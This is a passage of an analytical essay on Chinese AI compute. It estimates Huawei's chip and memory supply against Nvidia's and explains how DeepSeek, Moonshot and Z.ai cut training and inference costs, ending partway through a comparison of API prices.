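China has only demonstrated EUV technology, and a prototype machine has yet to make a chip. In October 2026 a Shanghai startup showed a 15-watt EUV light source. In *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, Li (2026) puts it three to five years from mass production. ASML's factory machines use sources of 250 watts or more. A wafer needs a fixed amount of light, so a 15-watt source would take about seventeen times as long to expose it as a 250-watt one. The light source is also only one part of the machine, and a factory would then need time to learn to use the whole system. The headline of Jo's *China talks up EUV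 progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (2026) is a fair summary. EUV probably won't allow China to meet Yao's condition on lithography before January 2031.

### Wafers and the share of chips that work

SMIC can make more advanced wafers than Huawei's AI chips need. In a 2025 forecast, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis put SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and expected Huawei's Ascend AI chips to need at most 20,000 a month. These wafers are also needed for phone chips and for other companies' AI chips. One such company, Cambricon, aimed to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware.

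SMIC does not publish its yield, the share of chips that work, so any figure for Ascend is a guess. But yield is known to fall as the die (a single piece of silicon) gets larger, because defects land on a wafer more or less at random and a larger die is more likely to contain one. If D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the area of the die in square millimetres, the yield is e^(−DA). In an example from Epoch AI, 70 percent of the dies for a 137-square-millimetre Huawei phone chip work, which implies about 0.0026 defects per square millimetre.

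A wafer has room for about 140 dies of 400 square millimetres or 80 of 665 square millimetres. At the same defect rate, 35 percent of the smaller dies would work but only 18 percent of the larger ones, so a wafer would produce 49 good small dies or 14 good large ones. Huawei's 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, used two of the larger dies, many of them made by TSMC and obtained despite the export controls. The 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, uses two dies of about 400 square millimetres and relies much more on SMIC.

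With 20,000 wafers a month, the formula gives this ceiling for the Ascend 950:

- 240,000 wafers a year × 140 dies × 35 percent = 11.8 million good dies
- 11.8 million ÷ 2 dies per chip = 5.9 million chips
- 5.9 million × 80 percent that survive packaging = 4.7 million chips
- 4.7 million × 0.5 H100e per chip = 2.4 million H100e

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only about 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026. At a 35 percent yield, that would take about 4,500 wafers a month. A supply of 20,000 wafers a month would limit production only if SMIC's yield were as low as 8 percent.

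Slow production delays the benefit of new capacity. SMIC and its partners take about eight months to turn a wafer into a finished Ascend chip, compared with about three months at TSMC for similar processes, according to a JP Morgan estimate reported by Tom's Hardware. Most of the wafers for Huawei's 2026 output therefore entered the factory between May 2025 and April 2026.

### High-bandwidth memory

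Memory now limits Huawei's output. HBM consists of thin memory dies stacked and connected vertically, and one bad layer can ruin a stack. If each layer had a 95 percent chance of success, 66 percent of eight-layer stacks would work but only 54 percent of twelve-layer ones. This may be why Epoch AI expects that in 2026 Huawei will ship the 96-gigabyte version of its Ascend 950DT chip, which probably uses eight-layer stacks, before the 144-gigabyte version.

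South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung and America's Micron dominate HBM. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks before American controls on HBM took effect around the end of 2024, and Epoch AI expects that supply to run out in 2026.

The Chinese replacement is in its early stages. CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary computer memory, was to begin limited production of HBM3E, the type in Nvidia's H200, by the end of 2026. Only 20 to 30 percent of CXMT's HBM3E works, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix, according to Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). One of Reuters' sources said that CXMT's HBM3E performed more like the previous generation, HBM3, in tests. Mass production could begin in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*.

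Huawei has also designed an HBM with twice as many data connections as the Korean companies' current product. It will present the design at a conference in February 2027, according to *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins* (Faisal, 2026). The design is weak evidence of how many stacks a Chinese factory can make.

Huawei has told some customers that its next flagship chip, the Ascend 960DT, will run largely on memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to a report in The Information based on unnamed sources and relayed in *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026). American rules bar both companies from selling that memory to China, and Huawei has reportedly asked some customers to find it themselves.

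Prices also point to a memory shortage. By September 2026 Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for an Ascend 950DT, up 20 to 50 percent from two months earlier, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Epoch AI had assumed a price of $20,000, at which Nvidia's B300 provided about 3.4 times as much low-precision arithmetic per dollar as the Ascend and no more memory bandwidth. At $37,000, the B300 provides more than six times as much arithmetic per dollar and nearly twice as much bandwidth.

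### Packaging and linking chips

Packaging, which joins the dies to their memory, is one of China's stronger steps in chipmaking. Chinese companies have done this work for foreign chipmakers for decades, and they can still import many of the most advanced tools. Huawei's plans depend on packaging. The company wants the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, to be four times as powerful as the 950, but SMIC's next process will fit only about 20 percent more transistors into each square millimetre. Most of the gain has to come from larger dies or more of them in each package.

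Huawei also plans to stack logic dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It has done this in part of a 2026 phone chip, but the first stacked Ascend is not due until 2030. Stacking is much harder with large dies. At the defect rate used above, both dies in a stack of two would work about half the time if they were phone-sized, but only about 1 percent of the time if each were 800 square millimetres.

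Huawei makes up for weak chips partly by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix system connects 384 chips at high speed, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, and a Huawei system due in late 2026 will connect up to 8,192. Every chip in Nvidia's rack can exchange data with every other at full speed, while distant chips in the largest Huawei system share connections that can become congested. Larger systems help a developer that has enough chips, but they do not increase the number Huawei can make.

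### Huawei's output in 2026

Since memory is the limit, Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output by counting the chips each source of memory can support. The total of 1.5 million chips matches a target the Wall Street Journal reported. The H100e figures below come from converting each row with Epoch AI's method.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower Chinese memory, not HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 |
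| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

The smuggling estimates are especially rough. Epoch AI infers them from unusual jumps in the revenue of two memory distributors and calls the result highly speculative.

Other published figures look lower partly because they count different things. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* cites a 2025 Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make up to 1.6 million dies. At two dies per chip, that is about 800,000 chips, roughly half the later estimate.

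Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips in 2026, with the computing power of 23 million H100s. On that forecast, Nvidia will ship about four times as many chips as Huawei, and each will be on average more than six times as powerful, giving Nvidia about 26 times as much total computing power. Measured by memory bandwidth, Huawei's share rises only to about 5 percent. The comparison leaves out other Chinese chipmakers, as well as Google and AMD, which add to the American total.

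The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others alone.

| Change | Huawei's 2026 output (H100e) |
|---|---|
| None | 880,000 |
| Twice as many SMIC wafers | 880,000 |
| SMIC's yield is 70 percent instead of 35 | 880,000 |
| CXMT's memory yield is 70 percent instead of 25 | About 1.1 million |
| No foreign memory | 500,000 |
| Every chip is as powerful as Nvidia's B200 | About 3.8 million |

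Performance per chip would change the result most, but it is also the hardest input to change, because it depends on denser transistors and therefore on lithography. Among the inputs that can change within a year, memory matters most. (The CXMT row assumes that Epoch AI's estimate already reflects yields of about 25 percent.)

By 2028 the main limit on Huawei should start to shift from the supply of HBM to the computing power it gets from each gigabyte. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei can get from Chinese suppliers, and 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte. Multiplied together, these mean Nvidia would produce almost 200 times as much computing power as Huawei would using only Chinese HBM. In 2028 the two factors become 11 and 9, and the gap is still about 100 times. Huawei would then make about 1 million H100e a year with Chinese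 HBM alone.

In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, China has eighteen times as much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) capacity as at the end of 2026, and Huawei makes chips equivalent to 12 to 18 million Nvidia H100s. That output is at least seven times the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025, so a Chinese company with a large share of it could train models far beyond those of 2025. But it is less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

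### Software for Chinese chips

Moving a model from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's takes engineering work. The model's calculations run through kernels, small programs written for a particular kind of chip. Developers write kernels for Nvidia's chips with CUDA, a software system that programmers have improved for almost twenty years. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, dates from 2018 and is much less mature. Engineers who move a model have to replace or rewrite its kernels, check that the new kernels give the same results, and find out why, when thousands of chips run together, some sometimes sit idle until others finish.

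DeepSeek ran into these problems when it tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips. Inference is easier to move to Ascend because it needs fewer chips to work together, and a failure does not put weeks of training at risk.

Huawei reported in 2025 that it had trained Pangu Ultra MoE, a 718-billion-parameter model, on about 6,000 Ascend chips at 30 percent of their peak speed. In January 2026 Zhipu released GLM-Image, an image generator that it said it had trained entirely on Huawei hardware. These cases show that training on Ascend is possible, but Huawei's engineers know the chips better than any customer does, and GLM-Image is much smaller than a leading language model.

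ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports that investors at DeepSeek's meeting asked more questions about training on Chinese chips than about anything else. Liang was cautiously optimistic about training on Huawei's chips, according to leaked minutes of the meeting. Huawei had reportedly allocated DeepSeek 16,000 Ascend 950s, which have the combined peak speed of about 8,000 H100s. If the Ascends ran at 30 percent of peak speed and H100s at 40 percent, the Ascends would do the work of about 6,000 H100s.

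Liang also said larger internet companies had received more Ascends and needed them more, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". DeepSeek was buying from Huawei mainly to support a Chinese hardware industry. If the minutes are accurate, one of China's best AI teams does not yet prefer Huawei's chips for its own work.

There are no good public figures for how long porting takes, but suppose fifty engineers need three months to get a new model design running well on Ascend. The work costs the same whether the company then uses 1,000 chips or 100,000, so ByteDance can justify it more easily than a startup can. If the work holds up the release, it also adds three months to the company's lag, which is a large delay for a country already seven to nine months behind.

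Huawei's software problem should shrink. Huawei built the Ascend 950 to support CUDA's way of organising calculations, so programmers should have less to rewrite. It has also published much of CANN's code. As more Chinese developers use the chips, they will find more faults for Huawei to fix. The gains could be large. In one test on identical Nvidia hardware, changing the program that serves the model raised output per chip from 1,920 tokens a second to 9,228.

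### Designing the chip and the model together

Lin hoped to avoid some of these difficulties by designing the next model and its chip together. A general-purpose chip has to run many kinds of model, so some of its silicon and memory is wasted on any one of them. A chipmaker that knows which model its chip will run can choose how much memory to pair with each arithmetic unit and how fast to make the links between chips. This is especially attractive in China, because SMIC cannot add many more transistors and memory is scarce.

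Huawei put the same Ascend 950 dies in two products, the 950PR for reading a user's question and the 950DT for writing the answer. Reading takes a lot of arithmetic but less memory bandwidth, because the chip can process many tokens at once. Writing takes more bandwidth, so Huawei reserved its scarce high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for the 950DT.

Alibaba's talks in 2021 show why deeper cooperation is hard. Besides asking about the transformer, the chip team asked Lin whether models would still be multimodal (able to handle images or sound as well as text) three years later. A wrong answer could have left Alibaba with a chip that was fast at calculations nobody needed. Lin also told the Beijing panel that he could not follow much of what the chip designers explained, and that they did not understand what his team was doing, according to ChinaTalk's translation.

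The answer to both of the chip team's questions turned out to be yes, which favours joint design, but only in hindsight. Parts of the transformer have changed considerably since 2021, and a chip tailored too closely to that year's models could still have run later models poorly. A company can reduce this risk by tailoring the chip only to features that are likely to last, such as large matrix multiplications, but then it loses some of the benefit.

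Google has designed its own AI chips for about a decade and trains Gemini on them, although Lin thought rich companies had little reason to design chips and models together. Joint design could help a Chinese company use its chips better, but at least one American competitor already does it and has access to TSMC's factories and Korean memory.

### Electricity

China's clearest advantage is electricity, though this helps only if it has the chips to use it. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and adds new capacity much faster, while American data-centre builders often wait years for a grid connection.

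Weaker chips use more energy for the same work. The comparison below spreads the chip prices given above over five years and leaves out the cost of buildings and networks. The power use and electricity prices are assumptions.

| Per H100e | Nvidia B300 in the United States | Ascend 950DT in China |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the chips | $17,000 | $74,000 |
| Chip cost per year | $3,500 | $14,800 |
| Power use, with cooling | 1 kilowatt | 3 kilowatts |
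| Electricity price per kilowatt-hour | 8 cents | 5 cents |
| Electricity cost per year | $700 | $1,300 |

Chinese electricity would have to cost a third of the American price to cancel out a threefold difference in energy use. But even free electricity would save the Chinese operator only $1,300 a year, while its chips cost $11,300 more. If Huawei could make enough chips to sell them for $10,000 per H100e, the Chinese system would use three times as much energy but cost $3,300 a year, compared with $4,200 for the American one. Cheap power can therefore make up for inefficient chips once the chips are cheap and plentiful.

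Power could also help China if shortages stopped American companies from using chips they had already bought. On the same assumptions, Huawei's 2026 output would need about 2.6 gigawatts, less than a thousandth of China's generating capacity, while Nvidia's would need 23 gigawatts. If 78 percent of Nvidia's chips went to the United States, matching its recent share of new compute, American data centres would need another 18 gigawatts in about a year. If they got only half of that, they would still add about 9 million H100e, ten times Huawei's entire output.

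## How Chinese developers get more from fewer chips

Chinese developers will be short of chips for years, so much of their published research is about needing fewer of them. Their models have a reputation for being cheap, which can mean that they take little compute to train, take little compute to run, or sell at a low price. Price doesn't necessarily reflect compute, because a company can sell answers below cost or charge whatever its customers will pay. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 with a method about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's, but K3 needs about three times as much arithmetic for each token. At launch, Moonshot charged more than four times as much for K3's output as DeepSeek had charged for V4 Pro's.

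### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

The most famous figure in this debate comes from DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, the Nvidia chips with slowed links. The training took this many chip-hours:

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
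| Post-training (teaching the model to answer users) | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

DeepSeek assumes that an H800 costs $2 an hour to rent. The total of 2,788,000 chip-hours, spread over 2,048 chips, is 1,361 hours each, or about 57 days.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) mentions that some people doubted these numbers, but simple arithmetic supports them. V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. Pre-training usually takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so V3 needed 6 × 37 billion parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Dividing by the total chip time for pre-training gives 343 trillion operations a second for each chip, about 35 percent of the H800's 16-bit peak. That is a normal speed for a well-run cluster, so DeepSeek did not need hidden chips to finish this run in the time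 it reported.

DeepSeek's report states that the $5.6 million excludes earlier research and experiments on designs, algorithms and data. If those took three times as much compute as the final run, the total compute bill would be $22 million. The $5.6 million also excludes salaries and the purchase of the chips. At an assumed $30,000 each, 2,048 H800s would cost $61 million, though if a chip lasts five years, a 57-day run uses up only about 3 percent of its life. A competitor with $6 million could rent enough chips for one such run, but it would have to get every design choice right the first time.

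When DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025, many reports left out these exclusions. They attached V3's figure to R1 and presented it as the whole cost of building a rival to OpenAI's best model. People were comparing the rental cost of one training run with American companies' budgets for entire data centres. On 27 January, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value as investors wondered whether AI would need so many chips.

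A fairer comparison is with another single training run. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an American open-weight model from 2024, took 30.84 million H100 hours to train, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, and V3 matched or beat it. DeepSeek used about an eleventh of the chip time, on chips with slower links. That is a large saving, but Meta had chosen a simple design that uses every parameter for every token, so other American models may have been closer to V3 in efficiency.

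### Using a small part of the model

Most of V3's advantage over Llama comes from its mixture of experts. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) puts training at 250 billion operations per token for V3 and 2,448 billion for Llama, almost ten times as many. (The rule of thumb gives 222 billion for V3 because it ignores the work of comparing tokens with each other.) Both models were trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens, so a tenfold saving per token is nearly enough to explain the elevenfold saving in chip-hours.

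Chips limit how much arithmetic a model can do, so V3 stores a lot of knowledge in 671 billion parameters but uses only 5.5 percent of them for each token. In most of its layers, a small program called a router scores 256 "experts", each a separate block of parameters, and sends the token to the eight with the highest scores. A ninth expert processes every token.

This design saves time only if the work is spread evenly among the experts. When the router sends too many tokens to one expert, the chip that holds it falls behind while other chips sit idle. Earlier developers discouraged this by adding a penalty to the model's training goal, but a strong penalty made the model worse. DeepSeek instead adds a small adjustment to each expert's score. After every training step, the software lowers the adjustment for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones. The adjustment affects only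 where a token goes, not how much weight the expert's output receives.

A mixture of experts does not save memory, because the chips still have to hold all the experts. It also adds traffic between chips. DeepSeek spread V3's experts over 64 chips in eight servers, so tokens had to travel to the chips holding their experts and back in every mixture-of-experts layer.

### Hiding the slow links

The H800's slowed links are rated at 400 gigabytes a second, counting both directions. In practice, DeepSeek got about 160 gigabytes a second each way inside a server, and the network between servers was slower, at 50 gigabytes a second. A token whose eight experts were on eight different servers would have had to cross that network eight times.

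DeepSeek therefore changed the model to suit the network. For each token, the router can choose experts on at most four servers. The token crosses the slow network once for each server, and faster links inside the server then pass copies to the chips holding the chosen experts. This limit rules out some combinations of experts that might have been slightly better, but it cuts traffic between servers by up to half.

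Even then, moving data took about as long as calculating with it, so a chip that waited for its data would be idle half the time. DeepSeek's scheduling method, DualPipe, gives each chip two batches of text at different stages, so the chip can calculate with one while data for the other is in transit. Ideally, this halves the total time. But each chip has to store two copies of its share of the parameters and use 20 of its 132 processing units to handle the data traffic.

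DeepSeek's model report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a finer version of the same idea. The software divides the experts into small groups and runs one group's calculations while the next group's data is still arriving. On Nvidia and Huawei chips, this made ordinary inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as a good system without the overlap, and up to 1.96 times as fast where quick responses matter most.

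The V4 report also calculates how fast the links between chips need to be. V4 Pro does 6,144 operations for every byte it moves between chips when sending a token to an expert. A link that carries one gigabyte a second can therefore keep up with about 6.1 trillion operations a second, and a 50-gigabyte link with about 307 trillion. Once a link can keep up with the chip, making it faster adds little. This helps explain why export rules that slowed the links did less damage than a large cut in arithmetic speed would have done.

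But scheduling can't hide every delay, because the tokens in a user's answer have to come one after another. Zhao and colleagues calculated that V3 could write at most 67 tokens a second for each user on servers joined by links of 50 gigabytes a second, and about 1,200 on Nvidia's 72-chip rack, which has links of 900 gigabytes a second. Both figures are theoretical ceilings, but the gap between them shows how much faster an efficient model could still run on better hardware.

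### Eight bits in place of sixteen

Developers usually train models with 16-bit numbers. An 8-bit number takes half the memory and half the time to move, and Nvidia's chips can do twice as many 8-bit operations a second. But eight bits can represent only 256 different values.

Software scales the numbers first so that those values cover the range it needs. Suppose most numbers in a large group are around 0.001 but one is 1,000. If the software scales the whole group so that the 1,000 fits, the small numbers round to zero. DeepSeek scales its numbers in small groups, so an extreme value affects only its own group. Each group is either 128 of the intermediate results for a token or a 128-by-128 block of parameters.

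Another problem is that the H800 chip keeps only about 14 bits of the running total when it adds up the products of 8-bit numbers. In a DeepSeek test with sums of 4,096 products, this caused errors of nearly 2 percent. DeepSeek's software now moves the total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 products.

With these corrections, 8-bit training worked almost as well as 16-bit training. In tests on two smaller models, the average prediction error stayed within 0.25 percent of the 16-bit result. DeepSeek kept the most sensitive steps, including attention, at higher precision, so training ran less than twice as fast as it would have in 16-bit.

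Judging by the chip-hours, 8-bit arithmetic and careful scheduling seem mainly to have kept the H800s busy. Each one did roughly as much arithmetic per hour as Meta's H100s did on Llama, or slightly more, even though their links were slower and the model sent far more data over them. Without these methods, the mixture of experts would have saved much less.

V4 stores most of its expert parameters in four bits. According to the V4 report, this doesn't speed up arithmetic on today's chips, though it could on future ones. For now, the benefit is lower memory use. V4 Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters would need about 0.8 terabytes at four bits each, compared with 1.6 terabytes at eight. That matters in China, where the supply of high-bandwidth memory limits chip production.

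### Serving more users from the same memory

The methods described so far mostly reduce arithmetic and data transfers. Running a model for many users also strains memory because of attention, the step that relates each new token to earlier ones. For each earlier token, the model needs a key to judge how relevant that token is and a value containing the information to pass on. Keeping these in memory avoids recalculating them, but the stored data, called the KV cache, grows with every token of the conversation, and the chip has to read it again for each new token.

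A standard model has many attention heads, which compare tokens in different ways at the same time. Each head has its own keys and values. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention compresses the keys and values of all the heads into one short list of numbers and stores only that list. During training, the model learns how to compress them while keeping the information the heads use.

Zhao and colleagues report how much memory each model needs per token. The example below applies their figures to a chip that has 60 gigabytes left for the cache and serves users whose conversations are each 30,000 tokens long, about the length of a short novel.

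| Model | Cache per token | Cache per conversation | Conversations that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 516 kilobytes | 15.5 gigabytes | 3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 328 kilobytes | 9.8 gigabytes | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70 kilobytes | 2.1 gigabytes | 28 |

Compression also saves time. An H200 needs 12.5 milliseconds to read 60 gigabytes, whether they belong to 3 users or 28. In that time it can write one token for each of them, so V3 gets about nine times as many tokens as Llama from the same memory traffic, as long as the arithmetic keeps up. (The example leaves out the time to read the parameters.)

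V3 also saves time by using a small extra module to draft the token after the next one. The main model checks the draft while it does its other work. The draft is right 80 to 90 percent of the time, which lets V3 generate text about 1.8 times as fast.

These methods became more valuable once models began to write long chains of reasoning and work for hours as agents. At a million tokens, even V3's compressed cache would take up 70 gigabytes of memory for a single user, and the model would still have to compare each new token with a million earlier ones.

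DeepSeek addressed the second problem in V3.2 with sparse attention. An indexer, which takes little compute, estimates how relevant each earlier token is, and the model does the full comparison only for the highest-scoring ones. If it selects 2,048 tokens out of a million, the full comparison covers about 0.2 percent of the text. The indexer still has to score every earlier token, but V4 does most of that scoring in 4-bit arithmetic.

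V4 compresses the text as well, in two ways. Some layers merge the cache entries of a few neighbouring tokens into one and use the indexer to choose among the merged entries. Other layers merge far more tokens into each entry, leaving few enough for the model to read them all. For illustration, one entry per 4 tokens would reduce a million tokens to 250,000 entries, and one per 100 would reduce them to 10,000. Merging loses detail, so every layer also keeps the most recent tokens uncompressed.

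With a context of a million tokens, V4 Pro needs 27 percent of the arithmetic per token that V3.2 needed and 10 percent of the cache. V4 Flash, a smaller model, needs 10 percent of the arithmetic and 7 percent of the cache. According to the V4 report, the cache is about 2 percent of the size a common attention design requires. In a 60-layer model, that design would need about 246 gigabytes for a million tokens, more than one H200 can hold, and 2 percent of that is about 5 gigabytes.

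Those savings apply to very long texts, and a figure like 27 percent holds only for users who send a million tokens. On short texts, attention is a small part of the work, and V4 Pro does about a third more arithmetic per token than V3.2 because it has 49 billion active parameters rather than 37 billion.

DeepSeek used its more efficient methods to build a better model, and V4 probably cost more to train than V3. V4 Pro has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token, that took 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, about three times the figure for V3. At V3's speed and price, the run would have taken 7.9 million H800 hours and cost about $16 million.

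### Moonshot's optimiser and attention

Moonshot has focused more on increasing what its models learn from each unit of training compute. Its main tool is a better optimiser, the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its parameters. Most developers use AdamW, which adjusts each parameter separately. Moonshot builds on Muon, which Keller Jordan and other researchers introduced in 2024. Muon adjusts each matrix of parameters as a whole.

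An ordinary update changes a matrix strongly in a few directions and hardly at all in the others. Muon makes the change about equally strong in every direction, so the model also learns from the weaker signals. Any update M can be written as UΣVᵀ, where U and V describe directions and Σ lists the strength of the change in each. Muon replaces M with UVᵀ, which sets every strength to one. Calculating this exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates it with repeated matrix multiplications. Moonshot reported in 2025 that Muon needed about half as much training compute as AdamW for the same result.

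In very large models trained with Muon, attention scores could grow until training became unstable. The model computes each score by multiplying a query from the new token by a key from an earlier one. Moonshot's remedy, QK-Clip, checks the largest score after each update and shrinks the query and key parameters if that score is over a limit. If the limit is 100 and a score reaches 400, QK-Clip halves both sets of parameters, and the score falls to 400 × ½ × ½ = 100.

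Stable training saves compute because a failed run wastes time on every chip in the cluster. On 2,048 chips at $2 an hour, each lost day costs about $98,000. DeepSeek adopted Muon for V4 but didn't need QK-Clip, because V4 rescales its queries and keys before multiplying them, which prevents the same problem. V4 also passes information between layers in a new way, with limits that keep the signal from growing as it moves through the model.

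Moonshot's other main contribution, Kimi Delta Attention, addresses the same memory limit as DeepSeek's compressed attention. The method, which Moonshot introduced in *Kimi Linear*, replaces the growing cache with a table that stays the same size no matter how many tokens the model processes. For each new token, the model looks up what the table already holds under that token's key, compares it with the new value, and writes only the difference. Older information fades at a rate the model can set separately for each row of the table.

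A fixed-size table can't keep every detail of a long text, so Moonshot uses ordinary attention in one layer out of four. The review *KV Cache Optimization Strategies for Scalable and Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) reports that Moonshot found this ratio the best compromise between accuracy and efficiency. The other three layers have no growing cache, so the cache shrinks by about 75 percent, which explains much of the saving. *Exact Linear Attention* (2026) puts the saving from such designs at 75 to 90 percent and reports that they generate text more than six times as fast at a million tokens.

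Another developer's results suggest that the method also works outside Moonshot. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes tests on models with 5 to 15 billion parameters, in which Kimi Delta Attention replaced an older fixed-memory design. Mathematics scores rose by 2 to 6 percentage points, and scores on a broad knowledge test rose by 5. The tests show that Moonshot's design beats a similar one, but they are weaker evidence of how it compares with full attention.

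### Kimi K3: efficient to train, expensive to run

K3 combines these methods at a much larger scale. Moonshot AI says in its announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), that the new design, together with better data and training methods, made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2. By that figure, K2's methods would have needed about 2.5 times as much compute to produce an equally good model.

Part of the gain comes from using a smaller share of the experts. K3 activates 16 of 896 for each token, or 1.8 percent, compared with 8 of 256, or 3.1 percent, in V3. Balancing the load gets harder with so many experts, so Moonshot devised a new balancing method for K3. It also changed Muon to update each attention head separately.

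K3 also uses a more compact design for its experts, which compresses the data before they process it. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka notes in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that this is essentially the design in Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra model. Another change, Attention Residuals, lets each layer choose which earlier layers to draw on. It adds about 4 percent overhead to training and about 2 percent to inference, but slightly improves results.

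Moonshot used its efficiency gains to build a larger model. K3 has 104 billion active parameters, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, more than twice as many as V4 Pro and over three times as many as K2. Even at four bits each, its 2.78 trillion total parameters take up 1.4 terabytes, so K3 needs at least ten H200s just to hold them, plus more memory for users' data. Moonshot recommends running it on systems of 64 or more linked chips, so a small company may be unable to afford to run K3 even though it can download the model for free.

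In November 2026 Moonshot cut the cost of processing long texts with K3.1 Pro. It kept the 69 layers that use Kimi Delta Attention and switched the other 24 from full attention to DeepSeek's sparse attention, which uses at most 2,048 earlier positions for each new token, as Raschka describes. Z.ai had already adopted the same method in *GLM-5* to lower the cost of running its model. DeepSeek took up Muon after Moonshot showed that it worked in large models.

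This borrowing saves compute that doesn't appear in any technical report. When one developer publishes a method that works, the others can skip many of the failed experiments that led to it. Chinese companies benefit a good deal because their chips are spread across many developers, each too small to test every idea. But American companies can read the same reports, and K3 builds on Nvidia's work, so useful ideas move in both directions.

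### Can GLM-5.4 match models three times its size?

Z.ai recently claimed that its 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.4 performs like a model with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. 송 explains that GLM-5.4 sends each token through the same 28 layers twice, while an ordinary transformer sends it through each layer once. The model gets the benefit of more layers without having to store more parameters.

This addresses the limit on memory capacity. At one byte each, 750 billion parameters fit on six H200s, while 3 trillion would need 22. The loop doesn't reduce arithmetic, since the second pass takes as much calculation as 28 extra layers would. It doesn't reduce memory traffic much either, because the chip has to read the parameters again for the second pass. It could still be worthwhile for a developer with many weak chips and little memory.

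A second pass would normally double the attention cache for those layers as well. GLM-5.4 avoids this by using one cache for both passes and storing extra entries only for the most recent tokens. It also reuses the first pass's selection of earlier tokens. Z.ai found that selecting them again made almost no difference.

Z.ai made GLM-5.4 by taking GLM-5, which it had released in February, and training it further as a looped model. The company reports that a model looped from the start did worse than an ordinary one trained with the same amount of compute. The loop is therefore a way to improve an existing model, and a developer still has to pay for the original training.

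The published scores come from a test model with 30 billion parameters. Adding the loop took about 10 percent more training compute.

| Test | Without the loop | With the loop |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 19.2 | 30.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 47.6 | 56.3 |
| AA-LCR (questions about long texts) | 40.3 | 47.7 |

These are large gains for 10 percent more compute. The looped model also wrote answers that were 2 to 15 percent shorter, depending on the test, which offsets some of the extra compute the second pass needs. But on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge, the gain was only a little over 3 points. That makes sense, since a second pass gives the model more steps to work something out but no more room to store facts. If the same pattern holds at full size, GLM-5.4 could match much larger models in mathematics and coding but still trail them in broad knowledge.

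A few early users support the claim. *中国大模型周调用量连续30周第一！智谱GLM-5.4上线 3万亿参数GLM-5.5预计12月发布* (东方财富网, 2026) reports that people who tried GLM-5.4 before its release rated it above Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has about 3 trillion parameters. Their impressions can't establish whether it is better in general or whether the loop is the reason, since better data or training might have helped a small model beat a large one anyway.

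Z.ai's plans suggest that it doesn't regard looping as a full substitute for size. *智谱GLM-5.4上线，3万亿参数新模型有望下月推出* (吕, 2026) reports that GLM-5.5, the flagship planned for December, will have about four times as many parameters as the current base model. If looping 750 billion parameters were as good as having 3 trillion, the company would have little reason to spend scarce compute on the larger model, unless it wanted to loop that model too.

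### What users pay

Developers choose which efficiency figures to publish, but users can compare bills. Companies that sell access to a model through an API, which lets other software use the model, charge by the token. They charge less for cached input, which is text the server has already processed, such as the earlier part of a long conversation.

| Price per million tokens | New input | Cached input | Output |
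|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | $1.74 | $0.0145 | $3.48 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, April 2026 | $0.75 | $0.075 | $4.50 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | $3.00 | $0.30 | $15.00 |

Which of the first two models is cheaper depends on the job, even if both use the same number of tokens. DeepSeek charged more than OpenAI for new input, less for output, and about a fifth as much for cached input.

| Invented job | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
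|---|---|---|
| Hard mathematics problem: 1,000 tokens of new input, 50,000 of output | $0.18 | $0.23 |
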